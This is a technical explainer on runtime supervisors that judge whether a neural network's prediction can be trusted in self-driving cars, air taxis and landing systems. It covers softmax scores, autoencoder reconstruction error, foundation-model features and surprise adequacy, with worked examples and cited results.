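# Runtime supervisors that decide when to trust a neural network

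## What a supervisor does and which failures it is meant to catch

A supervisor is a software component that runs alongside a trained neural network and decides, for each input, whether the rest of the system may use the network's prediction. Engineers add one because a network learns its task from examples and still makes some errors however well it is trained. When the supervisor rejects a prediction, the system does something safer instead. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) mentions a self-driving car that turns on its warning lights and slowly stops, and a diagnostic program that hands a medical image to a doctor. The monitored network is called the "supervised network", which is unrelated to supervised learning (training on labelled examples).

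### Layers, activations and misplaced confidence

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, which feeds the next layer. For a camera image, the first list holds the pixel values. Each neuron in a layer produces one number of the layer's output. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight set during training, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero. A layer's full output for one input is called the activation vector. If the layer has 500 neurons, this vector is a point in a 500-dimensional space, so one can measure its distance from the points that the training images produced.

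In a classifier the last layer gives one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For raw scores z_1 to z_k, the softmax output for class i is

exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_k)).

Softmax converts raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first raw score rises to 6 and the others stay the same, its softmax value rises to 0.99.

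A network's largest softmax output is an unreliable estimate of the probability that its answer is right. The outputs for the known classes always sum to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these". The exponential also stretches the gaps between raw scores, and training shapes those scores only on the examples it has. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained networks to read handwritten digits and then fed in 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of the pictures, the network was confidently wrong, giving some digit a probability between 0.95 and 1.

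### Score, threshold, fallback

A supervisor has three parts: a score, a threshold and a fallback. Suppose a car is driving on a foggy motorway, but its network was trained on motorway images in sunshine. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) includes this pairing among its test cases, though the numbers used here are invented. The network processes a camera frame, and its largest softmax output is 0.55, for "car". In the simplest design that the paper works through, the supervisor's score is 1 minus the largest softmax output, so here it is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. That is above the 0.30 threshold the engineers have chosen, so the supervisor rejects the prediction, and the software that plans the car's path never receives the label "car". The fallback takes over instead. Henriksson and colleagues want the fallback to contain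 no machine learning, so that engineers can certify it by conventional methods.

If the softmax output had been 0.98, the score would have been 0.02 and the supervisor would have accepted the label, whether or not the object was a car. During operation the supervisor has no correct answer to check against, so it must rely on indirect signs. Cheng and colleagues list a second sensor, knowledge of the domain such as the laws of motion, consistency from one frame to the next, and the network's own decision mechanism. They also point out that the signs must come quickly. At ten frames a second, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels three metres for every frame that passes before the alarm.

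### From safety envelope to safety cage

The pattern is older than deep learning and comes from dependability engineering, the discipline of building systems that stay safe when parts of them fail. One ancestor is the recovery block, which Johnson describes in *Software Design Techniques*. A programmer writes an acceptance test for a software module, and if the module fails the test, the system restores its earlier state and runs an alternative. Johnson cautions that restoring the computer's memory does not undo what the module has already done to the equipment it controls.

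For a machine that moves, the check has to come before the command reaches the motors. The Simplex architecture does this with a monitor that switches between a complex, high-performing controller that can't be fully verified and a simple one that can. Crenshaw (2008) credits the idea to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first wanted it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems, and they still have to design a new switching rule for each use.

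That rule depends on a safety envelope, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system out of harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains why this set has to be smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The paper's main example is an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up. The system needed no model of the pilot and would have done the same for any controller, human or neural, which makes the approach attractive for networks that nobody can verify.

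Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to perception in *Safely Entering the Deep*, after workshops with Swedish automotive experts. They put a "safety cage" around the network to check whether an input falls within the region that training covered. If it doesn't, the cage redirects the system to a "safe track" without machine learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the older Simplex pattern as the basis of its runtime layer for machines that use large general-purpose networks.

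The F-16's system compares measurements with limits and assumes the measurements are correct. A perception network produces the measurements, so its supervisor cannot make that assumption. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) starts with a robot that must not hit a person, where a rule can simply compare the braking distance with the distance that a laser reports. This rule fails on a road, because a car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down a little for a moving vehicle. A laser cannot tell them apart, so the car needs the network whose output is in doubt. A 2019 keynote talk, *Edge Cases and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes the same distinction between planning, which a fixed envelope might make safe, and learned perception, which is the harder problem. A perception supervisor has the same structure as Simplex but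 lacks its guarantee, because the supervisor's score is a statistical guess.

Names for supervisors vary by community. Weiss and Tonella list "monitoring", "prediction validation", "input validation" and "misbehavior prediction" from software research. Ferreira and colleagues report that safety engineers also use "safety kernel", "safety manager", "safety bag" and "emergency layer". Control engineers prefer "run time assurance" or "safety filter", and the usual word in reinforcement learning is "shield". *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) uses "dependability cage". These terms are loose synonyms at best. A control engineer's filter may adjust a command slightly, whereas the supervisors here accept or reject a prediction.

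### Three questions about one input

Papers on supervisors shift easily between three questions: whether the engineers built the system for this input, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether the network will get it right. The answers can differ for a single image.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish them using the example of a network that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which the system should work. In this example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within 4 degrees of the runway's line, with limits on its tilt and heading. It must also be clear daylight, with the runway in full view. An image taken outside these conditions violates the ODD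 regardless of the network's output.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those drawn from the training distribution. This differs from an input outside the ODD, because the training data may not represent the ODD, even though engineers are supposed to collect data that do. In the public dataset that Dario and colleagues used, only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, lay inside the ODD. They discarded the rest before training.

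*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a network's model scope as the set of inputs x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. Changing the network's weights changes the scope, even if the ODD and the training data stay the same. Nobody can write the scope down, because that would require the true answer for every possible input.

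Guérin and colleagues use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to show that a network can be right about unfamiliar images and wrong about familiar ones. Their network labelled 93.7% of the test photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% when the researchers increased the brightness by factors of 2, 3 and 4. At factor 4 it still recognised a washed-out cat, yet it mistook a frog in an unaltered photograph for a ship. A supervisor that blocks whatever looks unfamiliar would have rejected the correct answer for the cat and accepted the wrong one for the frog. Classifiers usually get some of their training images wrong too, as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out.

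The brightness series also shows how arbitrary the OOD label can be. At factor 2, four answers in five are still right, and nothing in the images marks the point where they become unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge supervisors by the errors they catch, and in their experiments, OOD detection was a poor proxy for this. Dario and colleagues agree but still keep all three checks, in series. The ODD check runs first, on position and attitude. A second check compares simple image statistics, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with their range in the training images. The network runs only after these two checks, and a last check examines its internal features.

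There is a good practical reason for this arrangement, since engineers can verify and certify an explicit rule about position in a way they cannot for a learned score. However, the rule covers only what the sensors report. The landing system's ODD excludes fog, but the dataset doesn't record the weather, so an image with artificial fog passes the ODD check and the later checks have to catch it. A supervisor should be judged on model scope, and answers to the other two questions give partial evidence about it.

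The term "out-of-model-scope" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies it to an input when the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features that its output normally relies on, which is a possible sign of error. Guérin and colleagues define the term by the error itself.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguous inputs

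Errors also differ in whether more training could have prevented them. Weiss and Tonella explain this with handwritten digits. One image could be a 1 or a 4, and no reader can tell which the writer meant. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input, so even a perfect network would face it. Another image clearly shows the Roman numeral IV, but a network trained only on Arabic digits has no way to get it right. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the training or a poor choice of network. A slight disturbance of the background can also cause it if the training images contained nothing similar.

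Adding Roman numerals to the training set would fix the second case but not the first, where the system needs a better input and might ask the user to write the digit again. The distinction also affects which score to use. The digit that could be a 1 or a 4 may be close to many training images, so a score based only on distance from the training data can easily miss it. A softmax output split between 1 and 4 would be a better clue.

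### Changed appearance, new content and attack

Ferreira and colleagues sort the dangers that arise in operation by what has happened to the input. One is covariate shift, in which an ordinary scene looks different because of snow, dusk or a faulty sensor. Noise removal or a backup sensor may still allow a correct prediction if the input is not too degraded.

New content is harder to handle. If a dog crosses the road in front of a network that has no class for dogs, any label the network outputs for it will be wrong, so the fallback must not rely on the same network for a better one. Semantic shift is an intermediate case, where the object belongs to a known class but looks or behaves unlike other members of that class. Examples include an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when all the training images were taken in summer. Cleaning up the image does not help with semantic shift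 because the image is already clear.

In a deliberate attack, someone alters the input to cause an error. For example, an attacker might paint black lines on a road so that the network reads them as a lane, or change an image too slightly for a person to notice. Ferreira and colleagues expect such inputs to fool general-purpose supervisors and call for dedicated defences. Dario and colleagues group attacks with the errors on familiar-looking data, which makes sense because an image that looks normal to a person may well pass any check on appearance.

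Even the best networks fail on some ordinary test images, and a supervisor has to catch these errors too.

### Counting alarms

A true alarm is the rejection of a wrong prediction, a false alarm the rejection of a correct one, and a missed error a wrong prediction that the supervisor accepts. Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions and 100 are wrong (invented counts again):

| | Prediction wrong | Prediction correct | Total |
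|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor rejects | 80 true alarms | 90 false alarms | 170 |
| Supervisor accepts | 20 missed errors | 810 correct and used | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The supervisor catches 80% of the errors and rejects 10% of the correct predictions. This reduces the share of errors among the predictions the system uses from 10% to 2.4%, but more than half of the alarms are false. The share of false alarms rises as the network becomes more accurate. If only 10 of 1,000 predictions were wrong, the same two rates would give 8 true alarms and 99 false ones. Whether so many false alarms are tolerable depends on the fallback, so some researchers measure the supervisor's effect on the whole system, as safety gain and availability cost.

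All these counts are for a single threshold. Lowering it lets the supervisor catch more errors but also causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases rejected as the threshold varies, and the area under the curve, AUROC, summarizes it in one number. AUROC equals the probability that a random bad case gets a more suspicious score than a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two wrong predictions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong prediction has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

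Comparing two AUROC figures requires knowing what each test counted as a bad case. Henriksson and colleagues tried their softmax supervisor on a network with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.857. They counted every image from a different collection, Tiny ImageNet, as a bad case. Some of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, including animals and vehicles, also occur in CIFAR-10, so the network may have labelled a few of these images correctly, and the test would still have counted them as errors. A second problem, which the AUROC does not show, matters more for safety. The network gave some wrong answers even on the images with the lowest scores, which any threshold would let through.

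## Measuring distance on the input before the network runs

Some supervisors check the input without examining the network's internals. They compare each camera image with the images the network trained on, and can reject it before the network produces an answer. Subtracting one image from another pixel by pixel is nearly useless, because shifting a street scene slightly to the left changes most of its pixels without changing anything that matters to a driver. These supervisors therefore reduce each image to a smaller representation before comparing it.

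### Four numbers per image

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor for a future air taxi, which must not land while anyone is standing on the landing pad. A network checks images from a downward-facing camera for people. The supervisor reduces each image to four measures, each between 0 and 1, which the engineers chose after interviewing perception experts.

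Brightness is the mean grey value divided by the largest possible value, 255. Saturation is the mean strength of the colours, which haze lowers. The supervisor uses entropy as a measure of contrast. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, the entropy is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), and the supervisor divides this by its largest possible value, 8. An image with half its pixels at one grey value and half at another has an entropy of 1, so it scores 0.125. To measure the amount of edges, the supervisor applies a Laplace filter, which responds where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and calculates the share of pixels with a strong response.

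Computing these numbers for every training image gives four distributions. Torens and colleagues fit each with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1, and pick a cut-off beyond which there are too few training images to trust the network. Rejecting only images with at least one number beyond its cut-off would miss unusual combinations. For example, if the dark training images all have few edges, a dark image full of edges, perhaps from sensor noise, might pass all four checks. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the four numbers together lie from the training average, in units of the data's spread and allowing for correlations between them.

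In October 2022 the team flew a six-rotor drone twelve times, with mannequins on the ground for all but the first flight, and recorded 6,993 images. For the last flight they stuck three layers of transparent tape on the lens to imitate blur. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value stayed at or below 0.01, compared with 0.1 or higher on the flights used for comparison. Any threshold between those values would have separated the two sets of images perfectly. However, the test covered only one severe fault, which the engineers chose themselves.

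A different check, which used flight data and not image statistics, produced a better result on the same flights. On 587 hand-labelled images, the network found 51% of the people, and 74% of its detections were right. Keeping only the images taken within the ODD's limits on altitude, speed and camera angle raised these figures to 87% and 96%.

Brightness, saturation and entropy don't depend on how an image's pixels are arranged, so a dog on the landing pad would barely change them. But they take little computation and are easy to explain to a regulator. In its guidance, the European aviation regulator asks for systems that can monitor both the range and the distribution of their inputs. Dario and colleagues use a similar check in their runway-detection experiment, and *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (2025) proposes an image-quality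 model for machines such as automated farm vehicles.

### Compress, rebuild, compare

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its first half, the encoder f, turns an image x into a much shorter list of numbers, the code z = f(x). The second half, the decoder g, turns the code back into an image x′ = g(z). Training adjusts both halves until x′ is close to x on the training images. The code is too short to hold an arbitrary image, so the autoencoder has to exploit regularities in the training images, such as sky above road. An image that lacks these regularities comes back distorted, and the supervisor uses the distortion as its score:

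d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) · Σ (x − x′)²

W, H and C are the image's width, height and number of colour channels, and the sum runs over every pixel value. The score is the mean squared difference.

An imaginary camera has four pixels, two showing sky and two showing road, with brightness measured from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In all the training images, the road is half as bright as the sky. The code therefore needs only one number, the sky's brightness b, and the decoder outputs (b, b, b/2, b/2). An ordinary frame with a little noise might be (0.82, 0.78, 0.41, 0.39). The best code for it is 0.80, which gives a reconstruction of (0.80, 0.80, 0.40, 0.40) and a mean squared error of 0.00025.

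If a white object appears on the road, the frame becomes (0.80, 0.80, 0.40, 1.00). The decoder cannot draw the object. The best code is 0.92, which gives (0.92, 0.92, 0.46, 0.46) and makes the sky wrong as well. The four squared differences are 0.0144, 0.0144, 0.0036 and 0.2916, and their mean is 0.081, more than 300 times the error of the ordinary frame.

The threshold has to be set from normal data, since nobody has a representative collection of the unexpected inputs to come. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, developed a way to do this for SelfOracle, a supervisor for self-driving cars. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) published the conference version under the same title. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve over the positive numbers with a shape α and a rate β, to the reconstruction errors from normal driving.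 This is a reasonable choice because if each pixel's error follows a bell curve around zero, the sum of the squares approximately follows a gamma distribution.

The engineers then choose a false alarm rate ε they can accept in normal conditions. The threshold is θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F(e) is the fitted probability of an error no larger than e. For one of SelfOracle's autoencoders, the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392, for an average error of 0.038. The threshold is then about 0.056 for a 5% false alarm rate and about 0.065 for 1%.

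### SelfOracle in the simulator

Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle on three networks that steer a car in the Udacity driving simulator. Each network had learned from human driving to turn a camera image into a steering angle. Nobody can say exactly which angle is correct at a given moment, so the researchers counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road.

The researchers recorded 124,638 training images in sunshine, on three tracks and at up to 30 miles per hour. All three networks could drive several laps in these conditions without a failure. The researchers then added a day-and-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, or combined the cycle with one kind of weather, and varied the intensity over 60 seconds. Rain, for instance, ranged from 100 to 10,000 drops per second. Including sunshine, there were eight conditions and 72 simulations of two laps each.

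One strange frame rarely sends a car off the road, so SelfOracle averages the errors of several recent frames and compares the average with the threshold. The researchers scored the recordings in windows of 30 frames, about three seconds. An alarm counted as true only if it came in the window that ended 50 frames, or more than four seconds, before a failure. An alarm in a window with no failure ahead counted as false, so a false alarm here refers to a stretch of driving rather than a single prediction.

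These are the results for all three driving networks together, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms:

| Method | AUROC | Failures caught | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 56% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 4% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
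| Prediction from earlier frames | 0.915 | 10% | 0.7% | 0% |
| DeepRoad (older tool) | 0.799 | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over codes, did best. Its false alarm rate in sunshine was close to the intended 5%, which supports the gamma fit. In changed conditions, only 405 of its 1,432 alarms preceded a failure, so nearly three in four were false. Stocco and Calzana's introduction pairs the 77% detection rate with a false alarm rate of 1%, but in their results table the same autoencoder caught 56% of the failures when the threshold was set for 1%.

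The method that predicts each frame from earlier ones ranked windows almost as well as the best method, but it caught only a tenth of the failures because its threshold was far too high. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on the threshold.

SelfOracle is also known for warning of failures up to six seconds ahead. The researchers varied the gap between alarm and failure and were surprised that performance barely dropped even at 60 frames. They advise caution about this result because they had designed the conditions to worsen gradually. SelfOracle may have been detecting heavy rain that was present long before the crash, without predicting the crash itself. The researchers also scored the recordings afterwards, so no car braked in response to an alarm.

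### Later tests on driving

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) gave SelfOracle a harder test, using recordings with 265 failures. Some failures came from extreme weather and darkness, and others from milder weather. The rest happened in sunshine, because the researchers who made the recordings had deliberately used badly trained driving networks.

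One rival was ThirdEye, which Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, had introduced as a successor that reads the driving network's attention maps, pictures of which parts of the image influence its output. They reported that it predicted 98% of failures up to three seconds ahead. The other rival was an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. The more their steering angles disagree, the higher the supervisor's score. Each cell gives the share of failures caught, then the share of alarms that were true:

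| Cause of failure | SelfOracle | ThirdEye | Ensemble of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather and darkness | 95%, 72% | 94%, 19% | 100%, 100% |
| Milder weather | 84%, 44% | 75%, 12% | 90%, 91% |
| Badly trained network, sunshine | 57%, 65% | 95%, 43% | 93%, 98% |

SelfOracle works well in extreme weather but badly when the fault lies in the network. This is expected, since a sunny road looks normal even when the network is faulty. Surprisingly, it still caught 82% of these failures one second ahead, though only 41% three seconds ahead. This is probably because the images become unusual only once the car is already drifting off the road, so the warning comes late.

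Like SelfOracle, the ensemble had no access to the faulty networks. Grewal and colleagues trained its members from scratch and ran them on recordings of earlier drives. The ensemble's advantage must come from being trained on the task, since its members had learned to steer, while SelfOracle had only learned to reconstruct images.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that a crash predictor built on an image generator caught 69% to 72% of failures, while SelfOracle caught 55%. But that SelfOracle figure matches the 2019 result for one driving network at the strict 1% threshold. At the 5% threshold, SelfOracle caught 76% of failures on the same network with 13% false alarms, while the new predictor's false alarm rate was 15% to 18%. The share of alarms that were correct can't be compared,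 because the new test had 480 normal windows and the old one had more than 3,000. SelfOracle also remains a baseline for work on test generation, as in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), where it had only 151 training images.

### Borrowing features from a pretrained model

DeepRoad, the weakest ranker in the SelfOracle table, described each image with features from a network already trained to classify a large collection of photographs. This was a good idea, perhaps ahead of its time, but DeepRoad then reduced the features to three numbers, and comparing them with those of many training images was slow.

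Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) return to this idea with much larger models in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. A pretrained vision model, left unchanged, turns each image into a list of 512 to 1,536 numbers. They compute these lists for the monitored network's training images, here the street scenes of the Cityscapes collection, and model how densely the lists fill the space. A new image gets a score that marks it as suspicious if its list falls in a sparse region. The method needs no examples of unusual images.

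The simplest version takes the cosine of the angle between the new list and the average training list. The most elaborate uses a normalizing flow, an invertible network g that reshapes the cloud of training features into a standard bell-shaped cloud. The density at a new feature list v is then

p(v) = N(g(v)) · |det J(v)|,

where N is the density of the bell-shaped cloud and the determinant of the Jacobian J corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around v.

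The researchers set each threshold so that the supervisor accepted 95% of ordinary Cityscapes images, then measured the share of unusual images it also accepted. The table shows this share for two pretrained models, CLIP and Grounding DINO, each used with a normalizing flow. CLIP was trained on pairs of images and texts, and Grounding DINO was trained to find objects that a text describes.

| Unusual images | Grounding DINO | CLIP |
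|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16% | 37% |
| Objects painted in by software | 2% | 43% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 21% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% |

On the real obstacles, Grounding DINO reached an AUROC of 0.95, while the best of seven established scores, all computed from a segmentation network's own activations or outputs, reached 0.80. The choice of density model matters as much as the features do. On the painted-in objects, the same Grounding DINO features gave an AUROC of 0.99 with the flow and 0.61 with the simple cosine. Pretraining also matters, since a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet photographs let through 53% of the painted-in objects, compared with 2% for Grounding DINO.

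These results measure how well the supervisor spots unfamiliar images. To test whether it also finds errors, Keser and colleagues took networks trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene and ran them on scenes from India. They measured accuracy as the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes. For one network the overlap was 43.6% on all the images, 46.9% on the more familiar half and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. Two other networks improved by similar amounts. The supervisor's score is therefore related to errors, but the system has to reject three-quarters of its images to gain less than six percentage points.

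### Good copies of strange images

The four-pixel autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct some images unlike any it has seen, a flaw that the white object did not expose. Suppose all its training images show bright daylight and it now receives a frame from late dusk, (0.20, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10). The autoencoder has learned to reproduce images in which the road is half as bright as the sky. This is still true at dusk, so it reconstructs the frame with zero error.

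Real autoencoders rebuild outliers well more often as their training data become more varied. *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2023) summarizes earlier comparisons, in which autoencoders worked well when the training data covered little of the possible range of features, but on richer data also learned to rebuild outliers made of the same parts. A shorter code would limit this but would also blur ordinary images. The SelfOracle version that Grewal and colleagues retested had a code of just two numbers, which may be enough for a few simulated tracks but seems very unlikely to be enough for a city. Density models on pretrained features avoid this problem because their score doesn't depend on how well the input is rebuilt.

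### What an input-only check cannot know

An input-only supervisor gives an image the same score whether the network it supervises is good or bad, and a better measure of unfamiliarity does not fix this. The failures in sunshine showed the consequence. An early experiment also suggests that information from the network helps predict its errors. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), a second network predicted a steering network's errors better from maps of what had influenced the steering than from the raw camera images.

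One partial remedy is to train the input check on the network's past mistakes. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, trace this approach to a framework called "alert", which predicts from general features of an image how accurate a given vision system will be on it. Other researchers adapted it to warn small drones of navigation failures. The supervisor still uses only the input, but it is trained to recognize inputs that this network is likely to get wrong. Engineers need many recorded failures to train it, and they have to collect new ones whenever they change the network.

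Defenders of input-only checks consider it an advantage that the checks don't use the network's internals. Keser and colleagues point out that a carmaker may have no access to the internals of a perception network from a supplier. An input check also keeps working when the supplier updates the network, provided the training data stay the same, and it does not depend on activations that may be wrong. However, the check is only partly independent of the network, because the two usually share a training set. If that set contains a thousand mislabelled cyclists, the check will treat cyclists as familiar even though the network may have learned the wrong label for them.

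Recent evidence suggests that a supervisor can work well without access to the network's internals. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained supervisors to predict a driving planner's failures. One that used the planner's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. Adding the internal features to the second supervisor brought no clear improvement. This supports supervision from outside the network, but not before the network runs, because the second supervisor needs the planned path, which is the network's output.

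Weiss and Tonella note that an autoencoder can run alongside the supervised network or before it. If it runs first and rejects the input, the network need not run at all. This saves the most when the network is large or runs on a remote server that charges for each request. However, an input check can take longer than running several small networks. On Grewal and colleagues' computer, SelfOracle took 12.8 milliseconds per image, while an ensemble of five small steering networks took 2.5.

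## Measuring distance in the network's own activations

Other supervisors let the network process the image, then score the image by comparing the activation vector in one of the network's layers with the vectors that the training images produced. The network computes these values anyway, so collecting them takes almost no extra computation.

Distances between activation vectors are also more informative than distances between pixels. A network should give a photograph and a slightly shifted copy the same label, so training tends to bring their vectors together in the later layers. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) assigned each test image to the class whose average vector, in the layer before the output, was nearest. On three image collections, this was as accurate as using the classifier's softmax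 outputs.

An image unlike any in the training data can still get a softmax output of 0.99, but ideally its activations would be far from those of the training images. However, these activations come from the same network whose answer the supervisor is checking. If the network gives an unfamiliar object the same activations as a familiar one, no distance formula can separate them.

### Surprise adequacy in three forms

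*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduces "surprise adequacy", a measure of how unfamiliar an input is to a given network. Kim, Feldt and Yoo wanted to choose test images that ranged from much like the training data to very unfamiliar. Because the measure gives one number per input, it can also serve as a supervisor score.

The likelihood-based form estimates how densely the training vectors fill the space around the new one. Let a(x) be the activation vector of input x in the chosen layer, and T the set of training inputs that the network assigns to the same class as x. The method places a small bell-shaped bump K, called a kernel, on each training vector and averages the heights of all the bumps at a(x):

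f(x) = (1/|T|) · Σ K(a(x) − a(t)), summed over all t in T

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

With natural logarithms, a density of 0.1 gives a score of 2.3 and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9. Limiting T to the predicted class matters because a vector can be typical of the training data as a whole but very unusual for a car. The tool SelfChecker uses similar density estimates but takes a vote across several layers.

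The distance-based form is a ratio:

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(t₁)‖ / ‖a(t₁) − a(t₂)‖

Here t₁ is the nearest training input of the predicted class, and t₂ is the training input nearest to t₁ from any other class. The denominator sets the scale, since a distance of 4 is small if the classes are 100 apart but large if they are 5 apart.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Two cars in the training data produced the vectors (3, 1) and (4, 1), and two trucks produced (1, 5) and (1, 6). A new image produces (4, 1.5), and the network predicts "car". The nearest car is (4, 1), at a distance of 0.5. The truck nearest to that car is (1, 5), at a distance of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The score is 0.5/5 = 0.1, so this input is familiar.

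Another image produces (4, 5), and the network again predicts "car". The nearest car is still (4, 1), but it is now 4 away. The denominator is still 5, so the score rises to 0.8. The label also looks doubtful because the truck at (1, 5) is only 3 away, closer than any car.

A third form uses the Mahalanobis distance, which the air-taxi supervisor applied to four image measurements. According to Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, researchers proposed it in 2020 to reduce the cost of labelling data for an autonomous driving system. For training vectors with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each neuron varies and which neurons vary together, the general formula for the squared distance is

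D²(x) = (a(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ).

If two uncorrelated neurons have standard deviations of 4 and 0.5, a deviation of 2 in the first adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 16.

The ratio form works only for classifiers because its denominator depends on class boundaries. The other two forms also work for a network that outputs a steering angle. Kim and colleagues applied the likelihood form to artificially distorted road images for a steering network, and images with higher scores tended to be harder to make out by eye.

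Their classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 were less accurate on more surprising test images. Their main detection test used adversarial examples, images altered just enough to cause an error. The distance-based form, computed from all the neurons, reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on digits and 0.72 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. The researchers fitted the detector separately for each attack, using 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 altered images, which an engineer could not do without knowing which attack to expect.

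### One cloud per class

The detector of Lee and colleagues models the activation vectors of each class as a bell-shaped cloud. Each class c has its own mean μ_c, but all the classes share one covariance matrix Σ. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

score(x) = min over c of (a(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ_c)

For classifiers, surprise adequacy originally measured distance from the class the network predicted. This detector measures distance from the nearest class, even if the network predicted another.

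The researchers extended the basic method by computing the score in several layers and combining the results with learned weights. They also altered each image slightly in the direction that reduced its distance, which widened the gap between ordinary and unfamiliar images. One test used a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the largest softmax output rejected 32% of the house numbers, the plain distance 55%, and the full method 96%.

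The 96% figure depended on tuning the weights on 1,000 house-number photographs obtained in advance. When the researchers tuned on adversarial images instead, it fell to 76%. On a similar network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the same change lowered the figure from 92% to 42%. The lower figures are a better guide to how a supervisor would perform, because its designers cannot collect unexpected inputs in advance.

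Why the method works at all is a puzzle, because the vectors of different classes do not really form clouds of the same shape. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, looked for the answer by splitting the distance into parts. The squared distance equals

D²(x) = Σ yᵢ² / λᵢ,

where yᵢ is the deviation along the i-th principal direction of the data and λᵢ is the variance of the training vectors in that direction. A small λᵢ magnifies even a tiny deviation.

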